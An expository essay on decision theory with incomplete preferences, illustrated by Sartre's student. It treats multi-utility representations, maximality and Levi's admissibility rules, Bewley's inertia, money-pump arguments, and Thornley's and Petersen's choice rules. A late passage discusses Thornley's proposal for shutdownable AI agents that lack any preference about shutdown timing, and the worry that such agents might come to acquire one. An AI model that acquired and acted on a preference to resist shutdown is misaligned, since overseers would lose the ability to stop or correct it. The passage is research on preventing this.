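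*p* ≽ *q* exactly when E*ₚ*(*u*) ≥ E*_q*(*u*) for every *u* in *U*.

The axioms are reflexivity (every lottery is at least as good as itself), transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that if *p* ≽ *q*, the preference still holds when the agent mixes both lotteries with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Continuity means that if each lottery in one converging sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the limit of the first sequence is at least as good as the limit of the second. The theorem holds for any finite set of outcomes and for many infinite ones. When preferences are complete, one function is enough, and this is the classic theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They remarked in 1944 that without completeness utility would become a many-dimensional vector, but they did not pursue the idea.

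The student's two scores can serve as the two functions. An even chance of A+ or B is worth 5.5 by commitment 1 and 5 by commitment 2. An even chance of A or B is worth 5 by both, so the agent prefers the first lottery even though it ranks neither A+ nor A against B. Incomplete preferences can therefore still guide an agent a good deal in choices involving risk.

If two functions both favour *p*, so does every weighted average of them. The agent can therefore add all those averages to *U* without changing any preference. Dubra and colleagues showed that two versions of *U* representing the same preferences can differ only through such averages, rescaling the functions, adding constants and taking limits.

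An agent can also maximise a single function that respects all its preferences, an approach Robert Aumann took in 1962. This always leads to a maximal option, one to which no available option is strictly preferred, but it may miss other maximal options. Such a function also loses information, as Dubra and colleagues explain in the 2002 draft of their article. Equal weights, for example, give A+ 5.5, A and B 5 each, and A- 4.5. This keeps A+ above A and A above A-, but it also puts A+ above B, which the agent never did, and nobody could tell from the numbers alone which preferences were the agent's own.

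### What the separate functions stand for

The theorem doesn't specify whether the functions in *U* are the agent's commitments, guesses at a correct weighting that it doesn't know, or something else. *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion* (Hájek and Rabinowicz, 2021) uses orderings instead of utility functions and treats each one as a permissible way to rank the options. There are usually several admissible ways to weigh the relevant respects of comparison against each other, and each produces one permissible ordering. An option is better than another, and one ought to prefer it, if it ranks higher in every permissible ordering. If permissible orderings rank two options differently, the options are incommensurable, and a person may prefer either.

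On this reading, the student who prefers leaving makes no mistake, and neither does a second student with the same values who prefers staying. On the ignorance reading, at least one of them would be wrong unless the options were exactly tied. Hájek and Rabinowicz also suggest thinking of a conflicted person as having a jury in her head, with one juror for each permissible ordering.

If each permissible ordering is treated as a juror, we can count how many favour each option. When nearly all of them put X above Y, Hájek and Rabinowicz call X *almost better* than Y. Calling the pair simply unranked would omit this near-agreement. For example, suppose A's score on commitment 1 rises from 10 to 40, and commitment 1 has a weight *w* between 0 and 1 while commitment 2 has the rest. A now beats B whenever 40*w* exceeds 10(1 − *w*), which happens at every *w* above 0.2. If all weights count equally,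 A wins at 80 per cent of them, up from 50 per cent before the change.

An agent cannot safely use such counts to end a deadlock, for two reasons. The first is that the count, like a sum of scores, depends on the units: with commitment 2 measured in half-points, A wins at only two-thirds of the weights. In their general model, Hájek and Rabinowicz let some orderings count for more than others, and they choose the weights to fit the value judgments they already accept. A share obtained in that way restates a judgment and can't support it. The second reason is that "almost better" is not transitive. In their example three permissible orderings rank four options:

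| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Ordering 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Ordering 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Two of the three orderings favour option 2 over 1, two favour 3 over 2, and two favour 4 over 3. An agent that always moved to the option with more support would go from 1 to 4, although every ordering puts 1 above 4. (Two-thirds is a low bar for "almost", but longer sequences give the same result with majorities as close to unanimity as one likes.)

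### Which options are permissible

Textbook decision theory permits an option only if it is at least as good as every other. If A and B are unranked, neither passes this test. Richard Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, takes this to show that the test is too strict, since an agent that can't compare two options should normally be free to take either. The usual replacement is *maximality*, which permits an option unless another available option is better. It permits both A and B, but if A+ becomes available, it rules out A and permits A+ and B. Bradley prefers a somewhat stricter test, but the two tests permit the same options when preferences are transitive, as the student's are.

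Now let C stand for a compromise, such as occasional work for the resistance close to home, that scores 4 by each commitment.

| Option | Score by commitment 1 | Score by commitment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

C is maximal because the agent prefers neither A nor B to it. A does worse than C by commitment 2, and B does worse than C by commitment 1.

Isaac Levi's rule is stricter. It permits an option only if the option is *V-admissible*, meaning that some permissible weighting makes it best. (Where the scores are expected utilities, Levi's term is "E-admissible".) With weight *w* on commitment 1, A is worth 10*w*, B is worth 10(1 − *w*) and C is worth 4. C matches or beats A only if *w* is at most 0.4, and B only if *w* is at least 0.6. No weight meets both conditions, so C is not V-admissible. This result doesn't depend on a common scale, because changing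 the units of one commitment changes the weights at which A and B are best but never makes C best.

*Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (Levi 2006) illustrates this with two allies in a war. One ranks immediate withdrawal first, phased withdrawal second and staying last, and the other has the reverse ranking. Levi sets each ally's best option at 1 and worst at 0. He calls the middle option *second worst* if it scores below 0.5 for both allies, and claims that it is inadmissible only then. But a middle option with scores *x* and *y* is best under some weighting exactly when *x* + *y* is at least 1, so scores of 0.3 and 0.6 also exclude it, although one ally puts it closer to the top than to the bottom. C is excluded because its scores of 0.4 and 0.4 add up to 0.8.

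An even chance of A or B is worth 5 by each commitment, which is more than C is worth by either. In general, if there are finitely many options and all weights are permissible, an option fails Levi's test exactly when some lottery over the available options does better by every commitment. An agent that is willing to toss a coin therefore has a reason to reject C that both its commitments support. If the agent can't randomise, or thinks such a decision shouldn't be left to a coin, the case against C is weaker, because C is worth something by both commitments, while A and B are each worth nothing by one of them.

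Levi considers maximality but rejects it as too lax. Whether he is right seems to depend on what kind of conflict the agent faces. If a correct weighting exists but the agent doesn't know it, choosing C is a mistake, because C isn't best under any weighting that might be correct. The same holds if the correct weighting is vague. But if there need be no weighting, as Raz thinks, it is unclear why an act must be best under one.

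Levi's rule also depends heavily on which weightings are permissible. If only the two commitments' own rankings counted, with weights of 1 and 0, then even an option that scored 9 by both would be forbidden, since each commitment has a favourite that scores 10. Levi avoids this by counting every weighted average of permissible functions as permissible too, on the ground that the averages preserve everything the original functions agree on. The uniqueness result of Dubra and colleagues supports him to the extent that adding the averages changes no preference. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish objected in 1989 that averages need not preserve agreement when the parties differ in both their probabilities and their values. This is a real difficulty for allies. An agent with two commitments and one set of beliefs doesn't face it. (The extreme weights need some care: with all the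 weight on commitment 1, an option that scored 10 and −5 would tie with A for best. The agent should therefore require an admissible option to be maximal as well.)

Both rules make some choices depend on the menu. A and B are both permissible until A+ is added, and then only B and A+ are. Levi's rule also permits C when the only alternative is A, and when the only alternative is B, but not when both are available. Under his rule, pairwise comparisons therefore don't determine what the agent may choose from a longer list. Levi accepts this, which follows naturally from his view that an act needs one weighting to support it against all its rivals at once. Maximality avoids this effect because an option that nothing beats in two separate menus is also unbeaten when the menus are combined.

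### Acting while the conflict lasts

Both tests leave the student with A and B, and on Levi's view he may take either while the conflict lasts. Levi treats conflict as a state of suspended judgment that calls for inquiry. Parties who disagree retreat to what they share, treat each other's valuations as permissible, and look for something that would settle the issue. If they have to act before they find it, they act with judgment still suspended. The student could look for better information about his prospects in England, or think harder about what he owes his mother. He could also look for an option better than C. A compromise that scored 6 by each commitment, for example, would be best at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6. Levi holds that agents can often reduce conflicts in these ways but can't always remove them.

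Levi argues that the suspended state is not ordinary uncertainty about which valuation is true, extending an argument that Savage made about probabilities. If the agent gave one valuation a probability of *x* and the other 1 − *x*, the two would combine into a single new valuation, and the agent would be committed to that one and no longer in suspense. Levi concludes that the valuations are neither true nor false, though he still thinks inquiry can give an agent grounds for changing them.

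The act then gives little evidence of what the agent prefers. Richard Bradley notes that when a person takes a banana instead of an apple, she shows that her preferences allowed the banana, but they may have allowed the apple too. To explain her choice, we may have to look to habit, social convention or how the options were presented. Some economists resist this because they define preference by choice. If the student leaves and refuses a small bribe to stay, they record a preference for leaving. But he might equally have stayed and refused the same bribe to leave, so under their definition he counts as preferring whichever option he takes.

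Sartre's student gives one of his values more weight by acting on it, while Levi's version of the student keeps both values as they were. Levi's version seems the more accurate description of someone who had no reason to prefer one side. But when the student faces the same conflict again a month later in England, V-admissibility does not require him to stay there.

### Secondary criteria

Levi also allows the agent to narrow the admissible options by criteria held in reserve. In 1974 he proposed comparing options by their *security*, the worst result each could bring. This doesn't resolve the student's deadlock, because A and B both get 0 when he judges each by the lower of its two scores.

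If the scores are less symmetric, the criterion's answer may depend on the units. Suppose A scores 10 by commitment 1 and 1 by commitment 2, while B scores 2 and 10. B wins because its lower score is 2 and A's is 1. But if the scores by commitment 2 are measured in thirds of a point, they become 3 and 30, and A wins because its lower score is now 3 and B's is still 2. The order of the tests also matters. C wins by 4 to 0 if the agent applies security first, but V-admissibility eliminates C if the agent applies that first.

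A more promising reserve criterion is a value that the agent holds but ranks below the others. The student may think that his own safety should count for nothing against his mother or France, but see no harm in letting it settle the choice when they don't. Using it this way is not arbitrary, but it means that he was not in a deadlock, because another of his values could decide the matter. It also gives safety more influence than he probably intended. Suppose that every weight is permissible and that staying is slightly safer. He will stay even if leaving would score 1,000 by commitment 1, because both options are still admissible. If he limited the weights to the range from 0.4 to 0.6, leaving would be the only admissible option once its score by commitment 1 passed 15.

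Reserve criteria can also make choices circular. A+ offers a better chance of reaching a fighting unit than A does, so it is more dangerous. Suppose B is more dangerous than A but less dangerous than A+. The student takes A+ over A because commitment 1 favours it and commitment 2 is indifferent. He takes A over B for safety, and B over A+ for the same reason. An agent that chose this way could end up worse off after a series of trades.

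### Leaving only when no commitment objects

Unlike Levi's rule, the *veto rule* gives the student a reason to stay where he is. Under this rule, an agent leaves its current state only if the new state is no worse by any of the agent's commitments. Someone at A moves to A+ but not to B, and someone at B doesn't move to A or even to A+.

*Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley, 2002), which first circulated in 1986, develops a version of this rule for uncertainty. The set in this theory contains probability distributions instead of utility functions, and the agent prefers one gamble to another if its expected value is higher under every distribution in the set. Suppose the agent thinks an event has a probability somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, and is offered a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. It will buy the bet if the price is below 0.4 and sell it if the price is above 0.6. At prices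 in between it does neither, because of what Bewley calls the *inertia assumption*, that the agent accepts a new alternative only if it prefers it to the status quo. Without that assumption, he writes, choices between incomparable alternatives "would be arbitrary".

He gives the assumption three forms, which differ in what counts as new.

- An alternative arrives that the agent had given a probability of zero. It changes its plan only if the new plan is better under every distribution.
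- The agent foresees the alternative and makes a plan for its whole life at the start. The plan uses later alternatives only where that brings an improvement under every distribution. Bewley proves that such a plan can also be maximal, provided that what happens with each alternative is suitably independent of the rest.
- The agent can't plan for everything, so it makes rough plans as it goes along and drops them only for an improvement.

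John Wentworth arrived at a similar rule in 2019, when he asked whether every agent that avoids sure losses must have a single utility function. His example is an agent that will not swap a mushroom pizza for a pepperoni pizza, or the reverse. He modelled it as a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences, that accepts a change only by unanimous consent. The agent keeps whichever pizza it has because at least one subagent objects to each swap. A market works similarly, since every trader can refuse a trade, and a market in general has no single utility function. Being able to represent an agent's preferences as a committee is no evidence that the agent has such parts, just as the number of lists was no evidence of the number of commitments.

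The three rules give the following results for the student.

| Situation | Maximality permits | V-admissibility permits | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | both | both | keep the current one |
| A, B or C | all three | A and B | keep the current one |
| A+, A or B | A+ and B | A+ and B | from A go to A+; from B stay |
| A, B or C, starting from nothing at (0, 0) | all three | A and B | accept whichever comes up first |

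An agent already at C stays there under the veto rule, because a move to A or B would lower the score of one of its commitments by 4 points. It may therefore keep an option that Levi's rule forbids.

The last row is more troubling, because the current state is bad for both commitments and neither rules out A, B or C. The agent accepts whichever of A and B is proposed first and then refuses the other, so the order of the proposals determines the outcome. This is the clearest case of an arbitrary resolution. A stricter form of the rule, closer to Bewley's, requires every commitment to gain. From (0, 0) this permits only C, because A does nothing for commitment 2 and B does nothing for commitment 1. But if C isn't available, the agent stays at (0, 0), the worst state for both commitments. When asked what his agent does if it has no pizza yet and must pick a topping, Wentworth replied that the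 preferences don't determine the choice, which depends on internal structure they leave out.

### What supports the status quo

Bewley describes inertia as an extra assumption that is consistent with rationality but not required by it. He grants that at the start of life it would be just as rational to choose a plan that is incomparable with the initial position. Two people with the same preferences may settle at different points and then both refuse to move. He says inertia simplifies life, because the agent changes its plans less often and can ignore many new alternatives. It also protects the agent against losing through a series of trades.

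These are general reasons for staying put, and they don't explain why the agent should be where it is. That can matter a great deal, as one of Bewley's examples shows. A person borrows against a future income of 5 in a good state or 3 in a bad one, and thinks the probability of the bad state is between 1/6 and 1/3. She makes her plan without considering that someone may later offer her insurance. When the offer comes, she refuses it because it is not an improvement under every probability in her range. Her refusal results from her failure to consider the offer earlier. Had she allowed any chance of it at the start, however small, she could have done better under all of those probabilities by borrowing slightly more and planning to accept.

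The veto rule's result also depends on what counts as the status quo. If it is the student's present situation, he stays at home. Bewley instead takes it to be planned behaviour, so if the student had arranged his passage before he began to have doubts, he would go to England.

One general objection to letting the past matter comes from *separability*, the principle that past decisions are irrelevant to rational choice. Under this principle, an agent should treat its options as if it were meeting them for the first time. Seamus Bradley's *Pick the sugar* explains how Adam Elga used separability against the proposal that an agent should follow its earlier plans. The veto rule conflicts with separability because a student who is already in England and one who is still at home may have the same scores for A and B, yet the rule keeps each where he is.

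The past often creates real reasons to keep the status quo. The student in England may have made promises to his unit, and coming home may be dangerous. His commitments can take these reasons into account, so they belong in the scores. Once the scores include them, the only thing left in favor of staying is that he is already there.

Seamus Bradley discusses a way for an agent to stick to a choice without relying on where it started. The agent identifies with one completion of its preferences, a complete ranking that keeps every preference it already has, and from then on always chooses the best option by that ranking. A student who gave commitment 1 a weight of 0.7 would leave and would not change his mind in England. But this replaces an unexplained starting point with an unexplained weight. A weight of 0.3 would have kept him at home, and nothing he already believed or valued favoured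 either weight.

The best argument for inertia is that the student's commitments to France and to his mother both support sticking to a choice once he has made it. If he set out for England, turned back at the border and set out again, he would serve neither. So once he is in England, he has a reason to remain there that he lacked when he was deciding whether to go. If he had stayed at home, he would have an equally good reason to remain there. Inertia can therefore justify keeping a choice, but if an agent uses it to make the first one, whatever put the agent in its current position breaks the tie.

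## Whether an agent with unranked options can be exploited

Bewley's inertia protects an agent against losing through a series of trades. Without some such protection, a trader can easily cause that loss. Suppose the agent holds A and a trader offers B for it. The agent doesn't prefer A to B, so it may accept. The trader then offers A- for B, and the agent may accept again because it doesn't prefer B to A-. It now has 9 points by commitment 1 instead of 10, and still has 0 by commitment 2. Neither trade went against its preferences, but together they left it worse off.

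Ruth Chang suggested this series of trades, a *money pump*, in 1997. If every agent with unranked options could be exploited this way, an agent that examined its own preferences would have a reason to rank A and B.

The best-known money pumps exploit circular preferences. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson (2022) describes a new professor who prefers contract C to A, B to C, and A to B. His dean charges him 20 dollars for each swap, so after three swaps he is back to contract A and has lost 60 dollars. The professor wants to make each trade, whereas the agent with the unranked options A and B is merely willing to trade and could stop at any point. Gustafsson calls a pump of this second kind *non-forcing* and says it is a poor scheme for the trader, who may end up swapping B for A and gaining nothing.

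An agent might still want a guarantee that it will never take the losing path. In *Ensemble Prospectism*, Kaivanto (2016) bases a choice rule on the set of all completions of the agent's preferences, and claims that the rule is immune to a "weak" money pump that Martin Peterson published in 2015. In a weak pump, the agent's rule permits the loss but does not require it.

### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

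Gustafsson turns the non-forcing pump into a forcing one. He first argues that an agent that knows both offers in advance should refuse B, for these reasons:

- It is irrational to knowingly pay for something one could have kept for free, so accepting B and then A- is an irrational sequence.
- If a sequence of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one choice in the sequence is irrational.
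- That choice can't be the second one. By then A is gone, only B and A- remain, and the agent prefers neither.
- So it must be the first one. Whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent will in fact do later, so accepting B is irrational even if the agent would then have kept B.

The agent should therefore keep A instead of moving to a choice between B and a worse version of A. This blocks the original pump but makes the agent vulnerable to another, which adds two options. A-2 scores 8 by commitment 1 and 0 by commitment 2, while B- scores 0 by commitment 1 and 9 by commitment 2. The agent starts with A, and the trader makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as the agent accepts one.

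| Offer | If the agent accepts | If it refuses | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A- | A-2 or B | accept |
| 2 | A-2 | B | either |
| 3 | B | A or B- | accept |
| 4 | B- | A | either |

The agent reasons backward from the last offer. At the fourth offer, it may keep A or take B-, since it prefers neither. At the third, refusing B would leave it with either B-, which is worse than B, or A, which it doesn't prefer to B, so precaution requires it to accept B. At the second, it is in effect choosing between A-2 and B, and it may choose either. At the first, refusing A- risks ending with A-2 and can't lead to anything the agent prefers to A-. It therefore takes A-, although it could have kept A by refusing all four offers.

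Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences are complete. He thinks it doesn't matter how unlikely these offers are, because whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on the situation it happens to meet. He also doesn't require the agent to have ranked everything in advance. It only needs a procedure that would produce a ranking if it compared the options, just as a calculator can add numbers without storing every sum.

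Sartre's student has no such procedure, and the argument doesn't supply one. Any complete ranking would protect him equally well from the trader, so even if Gustafsson is right, the student learns only that he should have a complete ranking, not which one he should have.

The argument also depends on separability, the principle that the veto rule violates. Gustafsson uses it to argue that the second choice in the original pump can't be the irrational one, because A is by then a sunk cost. He uses it again at the fourth offer in the longer series. If an agent that had refused B would never go on to accept B-, refusing B would carry no risk, and the agent wouldn't need to accept A- at the start. Gustafsson recognises that such a binding tie-breaker would block his argument, so he defends separability at length.

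### What the veto rule gives up

The veto rule blocks both pumps. Commitment 1 rules out trading A for B, A-, A-2 or B-, so an agent that holds A keeps it throughout.

The rule fails if we reverse the direction of the last change. Suppose the trader offers B for A and, if the agent accepts, offers A+ for B. The agent vetoes the first trade and keeps A, so it loses nothing it held. But it misses a sure gain, because accepting both trades would have given it A+, which is better than A by commitment 1 and no worse by commitment 2.

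In 2019, Wentworth used the veto committee to argue that incomplete preferences need not lead to losses. He later changed his mind and credits Nate Soares with persuading him. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that an agent with incomplete preferences can do better by its own standards if it first makes them more complete.

### A contract between two subagents

Their example is a pizza that John and David must share. Each has a complete ranking of the toppings.

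| Topping | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

David and John start with a cheese pizza and get, say, three chances to swap their current pizza for one with a random topping. They swap only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy more than either and John likes it less than either, so as a pair they don't rank anchovy against the other two. They can get stuck with mushroom even when swapping to anchovy and then to pepperoni would have given them a pizza they both prefer.

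Before the offers begin, John and David could sign a contract. John would promise not to veto a swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David would promise not to veto one from anchovy to pepperoni. The pair would then have a complete ranking, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether both gain depends on how likely each offer is. If chances to swap anchovy for pepperoni were much more common than chances to swap mushroom for anchovy, David would lose a lot of anchovy and get little back. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a random draw when John and David sign the contract. The draw determines which of the two promises take effect, with probabilities that leave the expected amount of anchovy unchanged.

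Wentworth and Lorell don't specify how often each offer comes, so suppose, for illustration, that each of the three offers is equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni, anchovy or sausage. The pair's chances of ending with each pizza, in sixty-fourths, are then as follows.

| | No contract | Only John's promise | Both promises | Random contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 14 | 13 | 19 | 17 |
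| Anchovy | 9 | 13 | 7 | 9 |
| Sausage | 37 | 37 | 37 | 37 |
| Change in John's expected utility | 0 | −5 | +7 | +3 |
| Change in David's expected utility | 0 | +7 | +1 | +3 |

Under the random contract, John's promise always takes effect and David's does so with probability 2/3. This leaves anchovy at 9, since two-thirds of 7 and one-third of 13 add up to 9. The only change from having no contract is that 3/64 of the probability moves from mushroom to pepperoni, which both prefer. (Both would also gain here if both promises always held, but John would get most of the benefit. Which contract they should sign is a bargaining problem.)

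The general argument applies whenever an agent prefers one state to another and does not rank a third state against either. Wentworth and Lorell call such preferences *strongly incomplete*. The agent can add a preference for the third state over the worse one with some probability, and a preference for the better state over the third with another. The first change makes the third state more frequent, and the second makes it less frequent. Because the frequency varies continuously with both probabilities, some combination leaves it unchanged. The agent then reaches the better state more often and the worse state less often.

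If no such triple exists, the agent already behaves as if it were maximising a utility function. Suppose X and Y are unranked and the agent prefers Z to X. It must then rank Z against Y, since otherwise X, Y and Z would form such a triple. It can't prefer Y to Z, because it would then prefer Y to X. So it prefers Z to Y as well. Unranked options therefore compare in the same way with every other option, and the agent can give them equal utility.

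Wentworth and Lorell conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent that can modify itself or bind its future choices has an incentive to complete them. In their words, "non-dominated strategy implies utility maximization". The student's preferences are strongly incomplete because he prefers A+ to A and ranks neither against B. If he had only A and B to consider, he would gain nothing by completing his preferences.

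### How much the contract argument assumes

Wentworth and Lorell list several weak points in their argument, including the form of the offers. In their model, John and David can accept an offer of pepperoni whatever pizza they have. If traders instead offered specific swaps, such as mushroom for anchovy, a pizza would also have value as something to trade. If many vegetarians were willing to give up sausage for mushroom, both John and David would want mushroom so they could trade it. Its trading value would fall as time ran out and change with news about the vegetarians. The contract would then have to specify a policy for responding to events rather than a fixed ranking of toppings. Wentworth and Lorell expect the argument to hold under this change, but they haven't worked it out.

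They also assume that John and David expect the same offers. The 2/3 figure came from giving all four toppings equal chances, and different expectations would give a different figure. If John and David disagree enough, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, though their disagreement would also let them make bets that benefit both. A single agent with one set of beliefs doesn't have this problem, but an agent with a range of probabilities, like Bewley's, might, because a completion that helps under one distribution in the range can do harm under another.

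Markets offer a rough test of Wentworth and Lorell's model. Wentworth and Lorell point out that most economists deny that a typical market acts like a single utility maximiser. If their model fits markets, someone could arrange the missing contracts and take a share of the gains. Nobody seems to have done so on a large scale, which suggests that either the opportunity is still unexploited or the model leaves out something important.

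The most serious weakness is what Wentworth and Lorell call inconsistent myopia. John and David consider the whole series of offers when they sign the contract, but only whether the next pizza is better than the current one when they trade. It is unclear why subagents that can plan that far ahead would not do so when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell reply that the foresight might belong to someone else, such as a designer, or to a process like evolution that selects among short-sighted agents.

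Elliott Thornley, a philosopher whose work the argument threatened, replied with two cases that help distinguish short-sightedness from incompleteness. In the first, the agent starts with A and can keep it, or take B and then get a chance to swap it for A+. In the second, the agent starts with B and can keep it, or take A and then get a chance to swap it for B+, which scores 11 by commitment 2. The agent is equally likely to face either case.

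| Way of choosing | Result when starting with A | Result when starting with B | Average scores by commitments 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | A | B | 5 and 5 |
| One step at a time, ranking A+ above B and B above A | A+ | B | 5.5 and 5 |
| One step at a time, ranking B+ above A and A above B | A | B+ | 5 and 5.5 |
| Looking ahead | A+ | B+ | 5.5 and 5.5 |

As Wentworth and Lorell say, completing its preferences helps an agent that follows the veto rule. But the two ways of completing them give average scores that the agent doesn't rank, so it faces the same deadlock when it chooses between them. The loss in this example comes from judging each trade separately, and an agent that looks ahead can do better than either completion without ever ranking A against B.

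Thornley argues more generally that an agent that can see the whole series of offers can avoid missing A+ by planning. An agent that can't see the whole series never learns that it missed A+, so the loss gives it no motive to change its preferences. This argument does not answer Wentworth and Lorell's reply about designers and evolution. A designer who expected a short-sighted agent to receive certain offers more often than others might well give it complete preferences. But that conclusion is weaker than the claim that an agent would complete its own preferences on reflection.

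### Judging whole series of trades

*There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley 2023) had already proposed that an agent with incomplete preferences could avoid Chang's pump with a policy of never choosing an option that it likes less than one it previously turned down. An agent that gave up A for B would then refuse A-, since it prefers A to A-.

He proves that this policy never requires the agent to choose against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict what it would do at each stage. Suppose an agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy could force a bad choice only if it ruled out Y, because the agent prefers X to Y, and left only Z, which the agent likes less than Y. By transitivity, the agent would then prefer X to both Y and Z, so an agent that could foresee this would have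 kept X.

Thornley later gave a more general version, which he named the Caprice Rule after a similar rule of Brian Weatherson's for agents with several probability functions:

- Don't make a series of trades if another available series leads to a result that is at least as good by every one of your utility functions and better by at least one.
- Choose arbitrarily, or at random, among the series that remain.

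The agent counts a series as available if the agent could have followed that series from the start, so A still matters after the agent has traded it away. The rule also covers the case that defeats the veto rule. If B can lead to A+, the agent rules out keeping A, because A+ is better by commitment 1 and equal by commitment 2.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, gives a related rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality, or DSM, and proves several results about it. It starts from Richard Bradley's slightly stricter version of maximality, known as strong maximality. An option fails this test if the agent prefers another available option to it, or is indifferent between it and an option that has already failed. Petersen applies the test to plans. At any point, a plan is permissible if and only if

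- it is strongly maximal among the plans still available; and
- no other plan that passes the first test was more choiceworthy at an earlier point.

In Chang's pump, an agent that has accepted B can still end with B or A-, and both pass the first test. A- fails the second test because it wasn't acceptable at the start, when the agent could have kept A. B was acceptable then, so the agent keeps B.

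The rules give these results for an agent that starts with A.

| Offers | Veto rule | Gustafsson's precaution | Caprice Rule or DSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, then A- | A | A | A or B |
| B, then A+ | A | B or A+ | B or A+ |
| A-, A-2, B, B- | A | A- | A or B |

The last row shows where Gustafsson's argument fails for an agent that follows either rule. If it turns down B at the third offer, it won't accept B- at the fourth, so it can safely refuse every offer and keep A.

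Petersen proves that when an agent knows which choices lie ahead, DSM lets it reach every outcome that was strongly maximal at the start and no others. The agent can be neither forced nor tempted into a foreseeable loss. The result extends to chance events if the agent's preferences stay the same and the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. The second condition is unnecessary if the agent works backwards from the end and considers only plans it would carry out. Strong maximality without the memory of earlier plans doesn't give the same guarantee, even for an agent that works backwards.

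Gustafsson could object that the second test violates separability. An agent that traded A for B must refuse A-, while an agent that began with B may accept it, though both now face the same choice. Thornley answers that sticking to a plan requires agents with circular preferences to act against a preference. To escape the dean, the professor would have to refuse a contract that he prefers. The agent with A and B never has to refuse an option that it prefers, because it uses its history only to choose between options that it doesn't rank.

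This answer seems right for the agent as a whole, though it may not seem right on commitment 1 alone. Once the agent has accepted B, swapping to A- would gain 9 points on commitment 1, and the rule forbids the swap. But at the start, keeping A is better on commitment 1 than taking B and then A-, and the two are equal on commitment 2. Neither commitment therefore gives the agent a reason to plan for A-, so the refusal to swap has a basis in the agent's values that the order of a list would not provide.

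### When the agent can't foresee the offers

Wentworth objected that an agent that looks ahead may still not know which trades it will be offered. When John and David decide whether to swap mushroom for anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will offer them pepperoni.

In reply, Thornley treats such a choice as a choice between lotteries. Suppose the agent holds A and a trader offers B. A coin flip will decide whether the trader then offers A+, which the agent would accept. Taking B now therefore gives the agent an even chance of ending up with A+ or B. The agent doesn't rank this lottery, which scores 5.5 and 5, against A, which scores 10 and 0, so it may keep A.

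Another participant in the discussion thought this too lenient and suggested that the agent should accept B. However the coin lands, accepting leaves the agent with either A+, which it prefers to A, or B, which it likes no less than A.

Thornley shows that the principle behind this objection leads to circular preferences. Let a coin settle the outcome of each lottery. The agent would have to prefer

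1. B to a lottery that gives B- on heads and A+ on tails;
2. that lottery to A;
3. A to a lottery that gives A- on heads and B+ on tails;
4. that lottery to B.

In each comparison, the preferred option gives a better result on one side of the coin, and the two results are unranked on the other. An agent that followed the principle would end up with the option it started with, and a trader could exploit it as the dean exploited the professor.

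Comparing lotteries by their expected scores avoids this circle, but it leads the agent to prefer an even chance of A or B to the compromise C, even though the agent prefers neither A nor B to C. This violates Negative Dominance, the principle that an agent may prefer one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) shows that an agent whose preferences are incomplete over a sufficiently rich range of options can't satisfy both Negative Dominance and the Independence axiom, which the use of expected scores depends on.

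Petersen's results for chance events use expected values and so assume Independence. An agent that gives more weight to Negative Dominance could keep C and deny that it had passed up anything better. Whether a rule protects an agent from foreseeable loss under uncertainty therefore depends partly on what counts as a loss, which is disputed.

### Trammelling

An agent that follows the Caprice Rule or DSM lets its earlier choices limit its later ones. Critics worry that after enough choices it will behave as if it had a complete ranking, an effect called *trammelling*.

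The worry matters in practice for AI. Thornley has proposed building artificial agents that have no preference between being shut down sooner and being shut down later, so that they won't resist shutdown or spend resources on influencing when it happens. This would be of little use if the agents acquired such a preference as they acted. Thornley's *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) develops the proposal further, with agents that have preferences only between courses of events of the same length.

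Petersen defines trammelling as the shrinking of the set of permissible options through repeated choice. He argues that this set doesn't shrink if the agent foresees its choices. For example, if the agent could end with A, A+ or B, only A+ and B are permissible from the start. If it heads for B, its later steps carry out that choice, but it was free to choose A+ instead. He compares the agent to a mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, an observer can predict where it will stop, but this doesn't show that the mule preferred water.

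As in the small-improvement test, adding an option can distinguish indifference from a preference gap. An agent that is indifferent between A+ and B must choose B+ if it is added, but an agent with a gap between them may still choose A+. Thornley gives a similar example of an agent that trades A for B, trades B back for A, and then declines to trade A for B+. The Caprice Rule permits all three decisions, but no complete ranking of A, B and B+ explains them if each trade counts as a sign of preference.

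Unforeseen offers are harder for Petersen to handle. Suppose the agent chooses B over A, expecting no further offers, and a trader then offers A- for B. Under an extended version of DSM, the agent must refuse because it could have had A. It must then reliably keep B rather than take A-, although it doesn't rank the two, and Petersen accepts that this is trammelling.

He proves that the effect has a limit. It occurs only if new options appear. Even then, we can divide the options into classes so that the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. The choice between the best options of each class always remains open. In the student's case, A+, A and A- form one class and B forms another, so the rule never settles the choice between A+ and B, however many offers the student meets.

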